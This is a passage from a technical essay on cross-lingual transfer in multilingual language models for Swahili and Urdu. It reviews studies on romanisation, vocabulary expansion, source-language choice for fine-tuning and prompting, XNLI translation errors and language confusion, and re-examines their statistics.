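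Developers of general-purpose models also have to consider whether romanisation harms high-resource languages. Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026), in *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, pretrained separate models for six languages, with and without romanisation. With romanisation, the average score over five tasks went from 81.0 to 80.7 for Hindi and from 80.3 to 80.7 for Arabic, differences well within the variation between runs. The Chinese average fell from 78.4 to 74.1, though a more precise romanisation system limited the loss to about two points. They found no sign that sharing more tokens caused interference when one model learned all six languages.

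### What romanisation loses

Romanisation can give different words the same spelling. The Urdu words سدا ("always") and صدا ("a call") both become *sadaa*. The Hindi words for "lentils" and "branch" begin with different *d* sounds, but simple romanisation writes both as *daal*. A model can often use context to distinguish such words. Ebing and colleagues found smaller losses in Chinese and Japanese when classifying whole sentences than when labelling individual words.

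Generating text is more difficult because most readers want the answer in their usual script. Husain and colleagues compared a fully reversible romanization of Hindi with one that imitates how people type the language. The reversible system used 3.98 tokens per word and the natural one 2.98, so exact conversion back to Devanagari would have required about a third more tokens. They chose the natural system and used another program to predict the original spelling.

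*TransliCo* (2024) avoids this problem by using romanised text only in training. It trains a model to give a sentence and its romanised version similar representations, then tests the model on the original script. It notes that Moosa and colleagues (2023) instead tested their Indic models on romanised text, so their method would require converting users' input as well.

Large models may already do something similar internally. *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026), a survey of this research, describes work from 2025 that examined the intermediate layers of English-centred models, much as Wendler and colleagues did. Latin-letter versions of words often appeared in those layers before the final layers produced the words in their original script.

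### Larger vocabularies

Developers can also reduce fragmentation without changing the script by enlarging the vocabulary. Conneau and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia in 100 languages with vocabularies of different sizes. Going from 32,000 to 256,000 entries raised average XNLI accuracy by 2.8 points, even though they narrowed the layers to keep the total parameter count the same. When they left the layers unchanged, going from 128,000 to 512,000 entries added more than 3 points. These averages don't show how much Swahili or Urdu gained.

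A larger vocabulary takes up many of a model's parameters. The smaller version of XLM-R has a vocabulary of 250,000 entries, each with a vector of 768 numbers. These vectors account for 192 million of its 270 million parameters.

Developers can add vocabulary entries to an existing model for just the language they need. In *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages*, Zheng (2026) added 21,000 to 26,000 entries to mBERT for each of seven languages, then continued pretraining on text in that language. Zheng gave the new entries either random vectors or vectors based on those of similar English words, found with the help of a bilingual dictionary.

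| Average score | Parts of speech | Finding names |
|---|---|---|
| Original mBERT | 21.1 | 22.6 |
| Expanded, random vectors | 53.6 | 41.0 |
| Expanded, vectors based on English | 54.2 | 43.6 |

The largest improvement came from expansion and further pretraining together, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Basing the new vectors on English added only 0.5 and 2.6 points, although it helped more in some languages, such as Maltese. Zheng suggests that languages closer to English benefit less from this step, but the main example is Scottish Gaelic, which the paper wrongly lists as Germanic.

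### Subword evenness

Some researchers have tried to explain why unrelated languages can be good sources by looking at how words are split. Pelloni, Shaitarova and Samardzic (2022), in *Subword Evenness (SuE) as a Predictor of Cross-lingual Transfer to Low-resource Languages*, cite earlier work in which Russian was a good source for Swahili. They propose that the best sources are languages whose words split into pieces of very different lengths.

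They measure the unevenness of a word by subtracting the length of its shortest piece from that of its longest. *Co-work-ing* has pieces of 2, 4 and 3 letters, so its unevenness is 2, while *co-working* has pieces of 2 and 7 letters and an unevenness of 5. They plot this figure against word length for a whole language and draw a line between two points on the edge of the densest area, at the longest words and the greatest unevenness. If the slope of that line is k, the language's score is:

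SuE = 180° − 45° − |arctan k|

A low score means uneven splits, which should make a language a good source. To test this, Pelloni and colleagues trained mBERT, XLM-R and mT5 further on each of 19 source languages, then measured how well the models predicted text in 30 low-resource languages, including Swahili. Sources with lower scores tended to give better predictions. The correlation was 0.56 for XLM-R, 0.40 for mBERT and 0.18 for mT5, though the mT5 result could easily be due to chance.

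But the measure doesn't explain the results for Russian. Russian scored 119.6° and English 118.0°, so English should have been the slightly better source. Instead, Russian did better than English with mBERT and was the best source of all with mT5. In a larger sample of text the order reversed, with Russian at 111.6° and English at 114.5°, which shows how much the scores depend on the sample. Scores rose or fell by an average of 9.5° between the two samples, while the whole range in the first was only 35°.

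The measure also gives each source language the same score for every target. It therefore predicts the same best source for Swahili as for Burmese, and it ranks Hindi 17th of the 19, although de Vries and colleagues found Hindi to be the best source for Urdu. Pelloni and colleagues report that low-scoring languages were better sources than the target's relatives, but for each target they compared the relative with whichever of five low-scoring languages did best, which favours their measure.

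Script is another possible explanation, because the best source languages in the experiment all used non-Latin scripts. Further training on French or Indonesian makes a model more likely to predict French or Indonesian words in Latin-script text, which could hurt its predictions in Swahili. Training on Russian or Japanese may have little effect on its predictions in Latin script. The experiment doesn't test this directly.

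### What Swahili gains from the Latin alphabet

Swahili uses the same alphabet as English, so its text needs no conversion, each letter takes only one byte, and any model built for English can at least represent its words. Names, numbers and some loanwords, such as *hospitali*, can also share tokens with English. Shared tokens may be one reason languages with a common script interfered less with each other in the ATLAS experiments.

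However, identical tokens can have different meanings. In a message to the Tanzanian clinic, *pole* would mean "sorry" and *wake* would mean "his" or "her", so the model would have to use context to distinguish them from the English words. A tokeniser built mainly on English can also split Swahili words in the middle of a meaningful part. *Inadumu*, "it lasts", consists of *i* ("it"), *na* (present tense) and *dumu* ("last"), but the tokeniser might start with the common piece *in*, which joins *i* to the first letter of *na*.

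A shared alphabet also doesn't make up for the lack of a closely related high-resource language. Muller and colleagues found that mBERT handled a new language well without further pretraining when it had already learned a close relative in the same script. Maltese, like Swahili, uses the Latin alphabet but isn't closely related to any high-resource language that uses it. Further pretraining on Maltese text raised mBERT's score for analysing sentence structure from 74.4 to 82.1. The shared alphabet makes English text easier to use for Swahili too, but Swahili text is still needed.

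## Choosing the language of the labelled examples

Most developers can't choose a model's pretraining text, but they can choose the labelled examples they fine-tune it on. Most use English because it has the most labelled examples. The Tanzanian clinic could train on the London hospital's messages in English, or first machine-translate them into German, Hindi or Swahili. Two studies report that German and several other languages work better than English as the source language. There is fairly good evidence for using Hindi examples to train a model for Urdu, but only weak evidence for using any particular foreign language for Swahili.

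### One training set in 15 languages

For *XNLI 2.0*, Upadhyay and Upadhya translated XNLI's English training pairs into the other 14 languages with Google Translate. They then fine-tuned the smaller version of XLM-R 15 times, once per language. Every training set had the same pairs and labels, so the models differed only in the language of their examples and the quality of the translation.

They tested each model on XNLI's original test set, which professionals had translated, and on a new version they made with Google Translate. The table shows some of the results.

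| Language of the examples | Swahili, original test | Swahili, new test | Urdu, original test | Urdu, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.0% | 68.7% | 65.0% | 73.7% |
| German | 66.5% | 70.4% | 66.9% | 76.5% |
| Greek | 66.6% | 70.8% | 67.8% | 75.7% |
| Hindi | 66.6% | 69.7% | 69.6% | 76.4% |
| Thai | 67.4% | 70.7% | 68.8% | 74.6% |
| Turkish | 66.6% | 69.5% | 68.4% | 76.7% |
| Swahili | 70.8% | 75.9% | 67.6% | 75.0% |
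| Urdu | 66.6% | 70.2% | 69.8% | 78.4% |

Based on the new test, Upadhyay and Upadhya identify Greek, Thai and German as the best source languages for Swahili, and Turkish and German for Urdu. English was the worst of the 14 foreign sources for both languages on both tests. They suggest using German instead of relying on English alone.

### How much of this could be chance

If a model answers a proportion p of n test items correctly, the standard error from the choice of items is:

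√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error for the English-trained model on the new Swahili test is √(0.687 × 0.313 / 5,010), or about 0.66 points, which gives a 95% margin of ±1.3 points. The margin for the difference between two models would be 1.8 points if they had answered different items, but it is narrower here because they answered the same ones. If exactly one of the two models was right on 15% of the items, or about 750, the margin for the difference would be 1.96 × √750 / 5,010, or 1.1 points.

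The choice of test items therefore probably doesn't explain Greek's 2.1-point lead over English in Swahili or Turkish's 3.0-point lead in Urdu, but it could easily explain the order of the other languages. The 13 sources other than English and Swahili all scored between 69.5% and 70.8% on the new Swahili test. If they were equally good and chance moved their scores with a standard deviation of half a point, we would expect the highest score to be about 0.8 points above the average, which is where Greek's was.

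The rankings also changed with the test. Among source languages other than English and Urdu itself, German ranked second for Urdu on the new test and Thai ranked last. On the original test, they swapped places. The same models answered the same questions in two translations, so a developer shouldn't choose between German and Thai on this evidence.

Training adds its own randomness, because the order of the examples and some of the starting values vary from run to run. *XNLI 2.0* reports no repeated runs. Three teams have fine-tuned this model on the English examples and tested it on the original items:

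| English examples, original test | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Published XLM-R result | 66.5% | 68.3% |
| *XNLI 2.0* | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| *Myanmar XNLI* | 64.2% | 66.0% |

The published result is an average of five runs. Upadhyay and Upadhya say they used their own settings because they lacked the computing resources to reproduce the original training. On the original test, their 13 source languages other than English averaged 66.5% in Swahili and 68.0% in Urdu, almost the same as the published English scores. By that comparison, English is an average source rather than the worst.

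The comparison is a little unfair, since better settings might have raised the other languages' scores too. But the English model looks unusually weak. It scored only 83.7% even on the English test, half a point more than the model trained on German.

Hindi's result in Urdu is better supported. Training on Hindi gave a score of 69.6%, 1.3 points above even the published score for English, and de Vries and colleagues also found Hindi to be the best source for Urdu, on a different task.

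### The same comparison on mBERT and mT5

Two years earlier, Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, had compared all 15 XNLI languages as sources on two other models, mBERT and mT5. They used the machine-translated training sets that came with XNLI. To measure how well a source S works for a target T, they calculated a relative score:

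relative score = 100 × (score in T after training on S) / (score in T after training on T)

For example, if training on English examples gives 60% accuracy in Swahili and training on Swahili examples gives 75%, English has a relative score of 80, because 60 is 80% of 75. A source language's advantage over English is its relative score minus English's. In this example, an advantage of 4 equals 3 percentage points of accuracy, because 4% of 75 is 3.

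| | Swahili, mBERT | Swahili, mT5 | Urdu, mBERT | Urdu, mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative score of English | 81.2 | 94.0 | 94.7 | 93.8 |
| Advantage of German | −4.5 | +2.7 | +4.0 | +4.1 |
| Advantage of Russian | −4.3 | +4.0 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| Advantage of Chinese | −9.0 | +4.8 | +3.6 | +4.5 |
| Advantage of Hindi | −4.2 | +1.3 | +7.5 | +5.7 |
| Advantage of Thai | −4.8 | +1.4 | −12.6 | +1.0 |
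| Advantage of the target language | +18.8 | +6.0 | +5.3 | +6.2 |

For Swahili, the results on the two models are nearly opposite. On mBERT, no other foreign language did better than English, while on mT5 all of them except Arabic did. Chinese was the best foreign source on mT5 but one of the worst on mBERT. Turc and colleagues suggest that how well a language works as a source depends partly on how the model handled it in pretraining. If so, the best source for Swahili may vary by model.

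Hindi was the best foreign language to train on for Urdu with both models. On mBERT, training on Hindi gave better results than training on Urdu itself. This is suspicious, because examples in the target language should normally be at least as useful as examples in a related language. The quality of the Urdu training set may be the cause.

Turc and colleagues recommend German or Russian for a different purpose, which is to serve many languages when a developer can afford labels in only one. Averaged over all 15 XNLI languages, German's advantage was 2.0 on mBERT and 2.2 on mT5, and Russian's was 1.6 and 2.5. (The researchers who developed the subword evenness measure had tried to explain why Russian is a good source.) On paraphrase recognition in seven languages, German's average advantage was 1.3 on mBERT and 1.0 on mT5. The paraphrase figures are averages of three runs, but Turc and colleagues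 don't mention repeated runs for XNLI.

### Whether translation itself helps

All of these training sets and tests are translations, except the English ones. Training on translated text may prepare a model better for a translated test, whatever the language.

Turc and colleagues tested part of this idea by training some models on the professional translations of XNLI's test items and others on machine translations of them, then evaluating them all on the development items. Averaged over the target languages, German's advantage over English was 1.2 with the professional translations and 0.6 with the machine ones. For Spanish it was 1.5 and 1.4, and for Russian 0.6 and 0.7. Machine translation therefore doesn't seem to make better training material than human translation. But both are translations, so the experiment can't show whether translated text has an advantage over original text.

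In *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) translated the English training pairs into Spanish and then back into English. Training on these pairs instead of the originals raised the full-size XLM-R's score from 72.7% to 74.7% in Swahili and from 74.0% to 75.6% in Urdu, while its English score hardly changed.

A developer can therefore gain up to 2 points without changing the language of the examples. On the original Swahili test in *XNLI 2.0*, training on Greek beat training on English by only 1.6 points, so translation alone could explain the difference. Translation could explain only part of Hindi's 4.6-point lead in Urdu.

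Agrawal and colleagues also trained XLM-R on Hindi translations of a third of the training data. It scored 75.3% on Urdu with Google's translations and 74.9% with those of an open translation model. Both scores are above the 74.0% from the original English examples but slightly below the 75.6% from the round-trip English ones. Hindi might have scored higher than round-trip English with the full training set. But a fair test of Hindi against English should use English examples that have also been through translation, and neither of the larger comparisons did that.

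### Errors in the Swahili and Urdu tests

The main purpose of that research was to check the XNLI test itself. Because the professional translators did not see the labels, a small mistranslation could change the right answer unnoticed. In one item, the English premise describes a day as "pretty scary" and the hypothesis describes it as relaxing, so the two contradict each other. The Urdu translation describes the day as *khoobsoorat*, "beautiful". A model that reads the Urdu correctly and answers that the hypothesis neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it is marked wrong.

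Agrawal and colleagues had native speakers relabel 200 randomly chosen pairs in each of three languages. The new labels matched the originals 90.5% of the time in English, 66.5% in Hindi and 60% in Urdu. With Google's translations of the English items, the match rate rose to 80% in Hindi and 71% in Urdu. Some of the mismatches may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than bad translation, because the Urdu annotators also agreed with each other less. Their agreement was 0.37, compared with 0.64 for English, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

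Nobody relabelled the Swahili items, so the evidence for Swahili is indirect. It comes from running an English-trained XLM-R, which scored 89.3% on the original English test, on three versions of the items:

| Version of the test | Swahili | Urdu | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translation | 72.7% | 74.0% | 83.5% |
| Google translation from English | 77.3% | 81.8% | 85.3% |
| Google translation, then back into English | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.6% |

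Agrawal and colleagues emphasise the difference between the first and last rows, which is 10.9 points in Swahili and 10.8 in Urdu, but part of it comes from the model being weaker in those languages than in English, the input language in the last row. The second row is a better comparison because the input is still in the target language. Its gains over the professional translations are 4.6 points in Swahili and 7.8 in Urdu, compared with 1.8 in French. Some of these gains may occur because machine translations are more literal, and therefore easier for a model, rather than because they contain fewer errors.

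The models in *XNLI 2.0* showed a similar pattern. The English-trained model scored 3.7 points higher in Swahili and 8.7 points higher in Urdu on the new test than on the original. The training data was the same for both tests, so the difference must come from the test, although the paper partly credits better training data for its higher scores.

These errors affect the measured gap between languages more than the comparison of source languages. The full-size XLM-R did 15.3 points worse in Urdu than in English with the professional translations, but only 7.5 points worse with Google's. About half of the apparent Urdu gap disappears this way, along with just over a quarter of the Swahili gap. A faulty test item tends to lower scores by about the same amount whichever source language is used, so it mainly hides differences between sources. If a fifth of the Urdu labels were wrong and two models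 did equally well on those items, a real lead of 3 points on the other items would shrink to 2.4.

### Errors in the training sets

Each language's training data is a separate translation, so bad translations can change how source languages rank. When Turc and colleagues trained mBERT on XNLI's original Urdu translations, its average relative score over the 15 languages was 11.4 below that of the English-trained model. In *XNLI 2.0*, a model trained on newer Urdu translations performed much like models trained on other languages. It averaged 75.0% over all the languages on the original test, compared with 73.1% for the English-trained model. The two studies used different models, but the better translations probably explain much of the change.

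*Myanmar XNLI* gives more evidence of this. Htet and Dras fine-tuned mDeBERTa, which is about the size of the smaller XLM-R, on XNLI's older Swahili and Urdu training sets and on a new Google translation into Burmese.

| Language of the examples | Score in Swahili | Score in Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 70.0% |
| Burmese | 73.2% | 73.1% |
| Swahili | 74.8% | 72.7% |
| Urdu | 67.9% | 66.7% |
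| English and Swahili | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| English and Urdu | 74.5% | 71.3% |

Training on Urdu examples gave the worst result in Urdu. Burmese examples did 6.4 points better, although Burmese is unrelated to Urdu and uses a different script. It's hard to see why Burmese would help more than well-translated Urdu, so the cause is almost certainly poor Urdu translations. Adding the English examples made up much of the shortfall. For the clinic, checking a sample of the translated messages may matter more than choosing between two foreign languages.

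### A different result for question answering

The clinic's message sorter only has to pick a label. If the clinic also wanted a system to find answers in a Swahili health leaflet, the XNLI results could mislead it badly.

Turc and colleagues took 6,800 Finnish questions from TyDi QA, a collection in which people wrote questions in their own languages. Each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. Turc and colleagues translated the questions and passages into English, German and Russian, trained mT5 on each version, and tested it on questions from Swahili speakers. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how many words a model's answer shares with the right one.

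| Language of the examples | Swahili score, mT5 | Swahili score, mT5 with less pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| English | 62.7 | 42.8 |
| German | 59.7 | 41.8 |
| Russian | 42.9 | 39.6 |
| Finnish (the original) | 60.2 | 50.7 |

Using Russian instead of English lowered the Swahili score by 19.8 points, though Russian had been one of the best sources for Swahili on XNLI with the same model. Russian also did 16.0 points worse than English when the researchers started from 14,000 Arabic questions.

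They could not explain the difference. One possible reason is that mT5 writes out its answers instead of marking words in the passage, and sometimes translates an answer by accident. A model that has learned to answer in Russian might find the right Swahili words but write them in Russian. On a different set of questions, mBERT, which marks words in the passage, scored an average of 2.8 points higher with Russian examples than with English ones across the languages other than English, German and Russian. That test didn't include Swahili or Urdu.

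The last column is for a version of mT5 pretrained on 32 billion tokens, split equally between languages, instead of a trillion. With this version, Russian was only 3.2 points behind English. But the gap shrank mostly because the score with English examples fell by 20 points, so a developer would have no reason to want this version.

### Newer models

The models in these comparisons date from 2021 or earlier, and all but mT5 only label text. More recent experiments cover fewer source languages or use a different kind of training, but they help show which findings still apply.

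Wijewardhana, Reyes and Ranathunga (2026), in *Which LoRA?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on XNLI using LoRA, which trains a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. With 20,000 training examples, the model scored 65.4% in Urdu when the examples were in English and 63.7% when they were in Urdu. With 2,000 examples the difference was much larger, 62.7% against 52.3%. Llama learned mostly from English text, so it may pick up a new task more easily in English. XNLI's Urdu training examples are also translations, and poor translation may have lowered the scores from training in Urdu.

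They then tried mixtures, with 5,000 examples in total:

| Share of examples in the target language | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| None (all English) | 61.1% | 65.4% |
| 1% | 64.4% | 67.2% |
| 10% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| 50% | 59.8% | 61.7% |

Replacing 50 English examples raised both scores, and replacing more lowered both. These are averages of three runs, and the spread between runs was 1.3 to 2.8 points, so neither gain is convincing alone. But the researchers tried six versions of the method on Swahili, Urdu and Hindi, and the 1% mixture beat English alone in 15 of 18 cases. The spread also gives some idea of how far off a single run can be, although the older studies trained on nearly 400,000 examples, which is probably more stable.

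*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 source languages using reinforcement learning, which many developers now use to teach models to reason. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The researchers trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 62 kinds of puzzle, in one language at a time, while rewarding them for reasoning in English. The table shows the models' average improvement in Swahili.

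| Language of the puzzles | Kinds of puzzle used in training | New kinds of puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| English | +17.3 points | +5.9 |
| German | +19.4 | +6.3 |
| Russian | +18.9 | +5.9 |
| Bengali | +19.9 | +6.6 |
| Telugu | +20.5 | +6.5 |
| Swahili | +32.2 | +7.4 |

On familiar kinds of puzzle, English was again the weakest foreign source, but English puzzles still produced more than half the improvement that Swahili puzzles did. On new kinds, English ranked in the middle, and Swahili's lead over the best foreign source shrank from 11.7 points to 0.8. Much of the gain from Swahili puzzles seems to have come from learning how those puzzles are worded in Swahili. The models' reasoning improved almost as much whichever language they were trained on. Dobler and colleagues ran each experiment only once, though averaging over nine models reduces the effect of chance. They did not test Urdu.

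Training on Swahili alone also severely reduced one model family's performance on new puzzles that contained English text. Many of the nine models got much worse at difficult maths in many languages when their training included no English problems. Developers who need a model to keep its other abilities therefore have a reason to include English, even when it isn't the best training language for Swahili.

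Studies of newer models agree no more than studies of older ones on which source language is best in general. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) reports that English and Japanese were strong sources on all four models it tested, while Russian and French were among the weakest. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) studies mixtures of languages instead of single sources and finds that a more varied mixture helps even languages that are not in it.

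### Choosing a source without labels

Since the best source varies by model, a method that examines the model itself may work better than a fixed list. Ebrahimi, Wiemerslage and von der Wense (2025), in *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer*, developed one that needs only unlabelled text:

1. Run text in the target language and in each candidate source language through the model, and record the vector for every token at a middle layer.
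2. For each token in the target language, find the five candidate tokens with the most similar vectors.
3. Count how many of these come from each candidate language, and rank the candidates by the total.

The ranking method was tested on part-of-speech tagging and on finding names. In the hardest tagging test, the five source languages it ranked highest gave XLM-R an average accuracy of 75.7%, compared with 60.1% for the five that LangRank chose. When every candidate had plenty of labelled data, the averages were 78.4% and 76.0%, a difference of only 2.4 points. In the hardest test of finding names, the difference was about 1.5 points. As few as 25 sentences in the target language were enough for a good ranking.

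The method works less well for languages that the model represents poorly, though Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that no source language is likely to help much for those languages. They didn't test the method on tasks like XNLI, so the clinic would still need a few hundred labelled Swahili messages to check whether the chosen source language had worked.

### Examples in the target language

The table shows how much higher scores were in each experiment with training examples in Swahili or Urdu than with examples in the best foreign language. The figures for Turc and colleagues are differences in relative score, and the others are in percentage points.

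| Experiment | Lead of Swahili examples in Swahili | Lead of Urdu examples in Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| *XNLI 2.0*, original test | 3.4 (over Thai) | 0.2 (over Hindi) |
| *XNLI 2.0*, new test | 5.1 (over Greek) | 1.7 (over Turkish) |
| Turc and colleagues, mBERT | 18.8 (over English) | −2.2 (behind Hindi) |
| Turc and colleagues, mT5 | 1.2 (over Chinese) | 0.5 (over Hindi) |
| *Myanmar XNLI* | 1.6 (over Burmese) | −6.4 (behind Burmese) |
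| Dobler and colleagues, familiar puzzles | 11.7 (over Telugu) | not tested |

Swahili examples gave the best results for Swahili in every comparison, even though they were compared with the highest-scoring of many other languages, a choice that favours those languages by chance. The lead was largest on mBERT, which had been trained on very little Swahili text. For Urdu, Hindi examples worked about as well as Urdu ones, which fits the close relationship between the two languages, but the poor Urdu translations probably explain part of this result. On the new test in *XNLI 2.0*, where both the training and test translations were recent, Urdu examples scored 2.0 points higher than Hindi ones.

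In all the XNLI experiments, the Swahili and Urdu examples were machine translations of English ones. The clinic could likewise translate the London hospital's messages, so a shortage of labelled Swahili is not by itself a reason to train on German or Greek. It could also keep the English originals in the training set. mDeBERTa did slightly better with English and Swahili together than with Swahili alone, and XLM-R did well with examples in all of its test languages at once. The translated messages would lack details specific to Tanzania, such as local names for medicines and the way patients there describe a fever, so the clinic would also need a nurse to label some real Tanzanian messages.

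## Examples in the prompt, and translating first

Few users of a chat model fine-tune it. The Tanzanian clinic would more likely use in-context learning, putting a few labelled messages in each prompt.

The language of the examples may matter less in a prompt than in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on thousands of Hindi examples can adjust parameters that the model also uses for Urdu, whereas four examples in a prompt mainly show the model which of its existing abilities to apply.

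### Four examples in 18 languages

In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested prompt examples in different languages on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used seven tasks, including XNLI, school maths and sorting texts by topic, and 18 languages, including Swahili. The tests exist in parallel translations, so the researchers could put the same four examples in the prompt in each language and try them with every target language.

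Examples in the target language worked best in only about 24% of cases, and English examples worked worst in about 16%. The tasks covered between 7 and 18 languages each, for a total of 81 combinations of task and target language. If the language of the examples made no difference, the target language would come first in about seven of these combinations, or 9%. It came first nearly three times as often as chance predicts, and English came last nearly twice as often. Both patterns are probably real, but neither is strong. In the fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, Swahili examples always worked best for Swahili.

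Results for Urdu examples are just as mixed. In *UrduBench*, Shafique, Mehboob and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 250 maths problems in Urdu, with and without a few worked examples in Urdu, and asked for step-by-step solutions. The examples raised the scores of 11 models, lowered those of another 11 and left one unchanged. MiMo 7B rose from 20.8% to 56.4%, perhaps because it had not learned to follow instructions and the examples showed it what an answer should look like. Gemma 3 4B fell from 64.0% to 44.0%.

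Some measures of similarity between the source and target languages predict fine-tuning results fairly well, but Philippy and colleagues found that they predicted little when the examples were in the prompt. Alignment inside the model, measured by comparing its last-layer vectors for the same sentences in two languages, predicted more. But a model that handles German well probably represents German sentences much as it represents Spanish ones, and it also scores well in German whatever language the examples are in. Because the researchers compared alignment with the scores themselves, some of the correlation may come from how well the model already handles the target language rather than how much the source language helps.

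### A correlation that would appear anyway

Philippy and colleagues also conclude that strong target languages are weak sources. They give each language two scores:

- The **recipient score** is the average result in that language when the examples are in other languages.
- The **donor score** is the average result in all the other languages when the examples are in that language.

The correlation between the two was −0.932. English, Spanish, German and Italian were among the weakest donors, and Thai, Telugu and Bengali were among the strongest.

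The donor scores are skewed because each leaves out the donor language itself. English's score excludes the easiest target, English, while Swahili's includes English and excludes a hard target. Suppose there are only three languages and the language of the examples has no effect, so the model always scores 80 in English, 65 in Hindi and 50 in Swahili.

| | Recipient score | Donor score |
|---|---|---|
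| English | 80 | (65 + 50) / 2 = 57.5 |
| Hindi | 65 | (80 + 50) / 2 = 65 |
| Swahili | 50 | (80 + 65) / 2 = 72.5 |

Swahili looks like the best source and English the worst, and the correlation is exactly −1. The same happens with any number of languages. If n is the number of languages, R a language's recipient score and T the sum of all the recipient scores, then a source with no effect has this donor score:

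D = (T − R) / (n − 1)

Every point R gains lowers D by the same amount. A correlation of −0.932 is therefore close to what we would see if the source language made no difference, so it can't support the claim that strong targets are weak sources. The claim could still be true, and one could test it by subtracting each target language's average from its results before comparing sources. The figures of 24% and 16% don't have this flaw, because they compare different sources for the same target.

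The comparisons by script and resources may have this flaw. Low-resource sources scored 0.119 standard deviations higher than high-resource ones, and sources in non-Latin scripts scored 0.113 higher than those in Latin script. These comparisons are fair if they include cases where source and target are the same language, because every source is then tested on the same targets. Philippy and colleagues don't say whether they do. If those cases are left out, in a task with 12 languages the flaw would give low-resource sources an advantage of one eleventh of the score gap between high- and low-resource targets. A gap of 1.3 standard deviations would be enough to produce the whole 0.119 difference.

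Even at face value, the advantage is small. It would be 1.2 points on a task whose scores had a standard deviation of 10 points. The clinic has no good reason to translate its examples into Telugu.

### Measuring gains instead of scores

Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, avoided most of this problem by measuring how much fine-tuning changed each score, so a donor language didn't look better just because the target language was easy. They fine-tuned nine chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on up to 300 examples of one task in one language, then tested each model in 11 languages.

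Training in one language raised scores on the same task in other languages by 1.25 points on average, about 62% of the gain from training in the target language itself. In 7.1% of cases, the score fell by a point or more. The target language accounted for 75% of the variation in these changes, and the source language for only 9%.

| Average change in points | As donor | As recipient |
|---|---|---|
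| Germanic (English, German) | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| Romance (Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese) | 1.35 | 1.52 |
| Indonesian | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| Chinese | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Arabic | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Indic (Hindi, Bengali) | 0.97 | 0.72 |

Here the good donors are mostly good recipients too. The correlation across the six groups is about 0.76, even though these donor scores also leave out the language itself, which lowers the correlation. The result doesn't directly contradict the one for prompts, because it covers only six groups and comes from fine-tuning, but it makes it less likely that good recipients are generally poor donors.

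Swahili and Urdu were not among the 11 languages. Hindi, the closest to Urdu, was one of the two that gained least. English also helped Bengali more than Hindi did, although Hindi is much more closely related to Bengali.

### How many languages instruction tuning needs

A model becomes a chat model partly through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers. Most of these pairs are in English, so developers need to know how much of the resulting ability carries over to other languages.

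*Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) reports that, for four models trained mostly on English, tuning in two or three languages was necessary and sufficient for effective transfer. *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024) reports that adding only 40 examples in other languages to an English tuning set made a model substantially better at following instructions, even in languages those examples didn't cover.

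*How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?* (2024) reports less encouraging results from tuning BLOOM, a multilingual model, on the same instructions in up to 52 languages. Adding a language to the tuning data generally improved results in that language, but languages left out gained little from those included, even if BLOOM had learned them in pretraining.

These results are compatible if a few languages are enough to make a model respond sensibly in many, but not enough to make it as good as it could be at particular tasks. The gains in the 2023 study were also for high- or medium-resource languages. A developer who wants good Swahili answers should therefore include Swahili instructions, though perhaps not many.

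### Answers in the wrong language

A model can interpret a Swahili question correctly and still answer in English. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) calls this language confusion. It can affect the whole answer, some lines or only a few words. The paper introduces a test in 15 languages and reports severe confusion in the Llama and Mistral chat models of the time. In Llama3-8B, most of the unwanted switches were to English, according to *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025).

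Models still sometimes answer in the wrong language. For *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), reviewers checked the language of 972 answers. Of these, 61.4% were in the requested language, 15.4% were in another and 9.5% were in a mixture. Most of the rest were too short to classify, such as a single letter.

Foreign text in the prompt can make a model answer in the wrong language, which matters for systems that add reference documents to the prompt. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) reports that models sometimes switched to the language of an irrelevant passage, and that the strongest multilingual model was the most vulnerable. Exact-match tests count such answers as wrong even when their facts are right, so some apparent gaps in knowledge between languages may come from models answering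 in the wrong language.

Examples in another language can also cause confusion. Philippy and colleagues ran the 15-language test with four examples in each prompt. They found more confusion when the target language used a non-Latin script, but less when the examples did. Neither similarity between languages nor alignment inside the model predicted confusion well.

Six of the eight models that Shafique and colleagues tested on maths problems wrote at least 98.8% of their answers in Urdu. Falcon H1 7B wrote 89.2% in Urdu, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 82.0%. The researchers' figures hardly support their conclusion that models which keep to Urdu also reason better. The correlation between the two is only about 0.16, and Falcon had the third-highest accuracy.

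### Translating the question into English

Developers can also avoid relying on transfer by translating the Swahili input into English, as in translate-test, and then translating the model's answer back into Swahili. The last step is trivial for the clinic's message sorter, which only outputs a label, but a system that writes a paragraph of medical advice would have to translate both the question and the answer.

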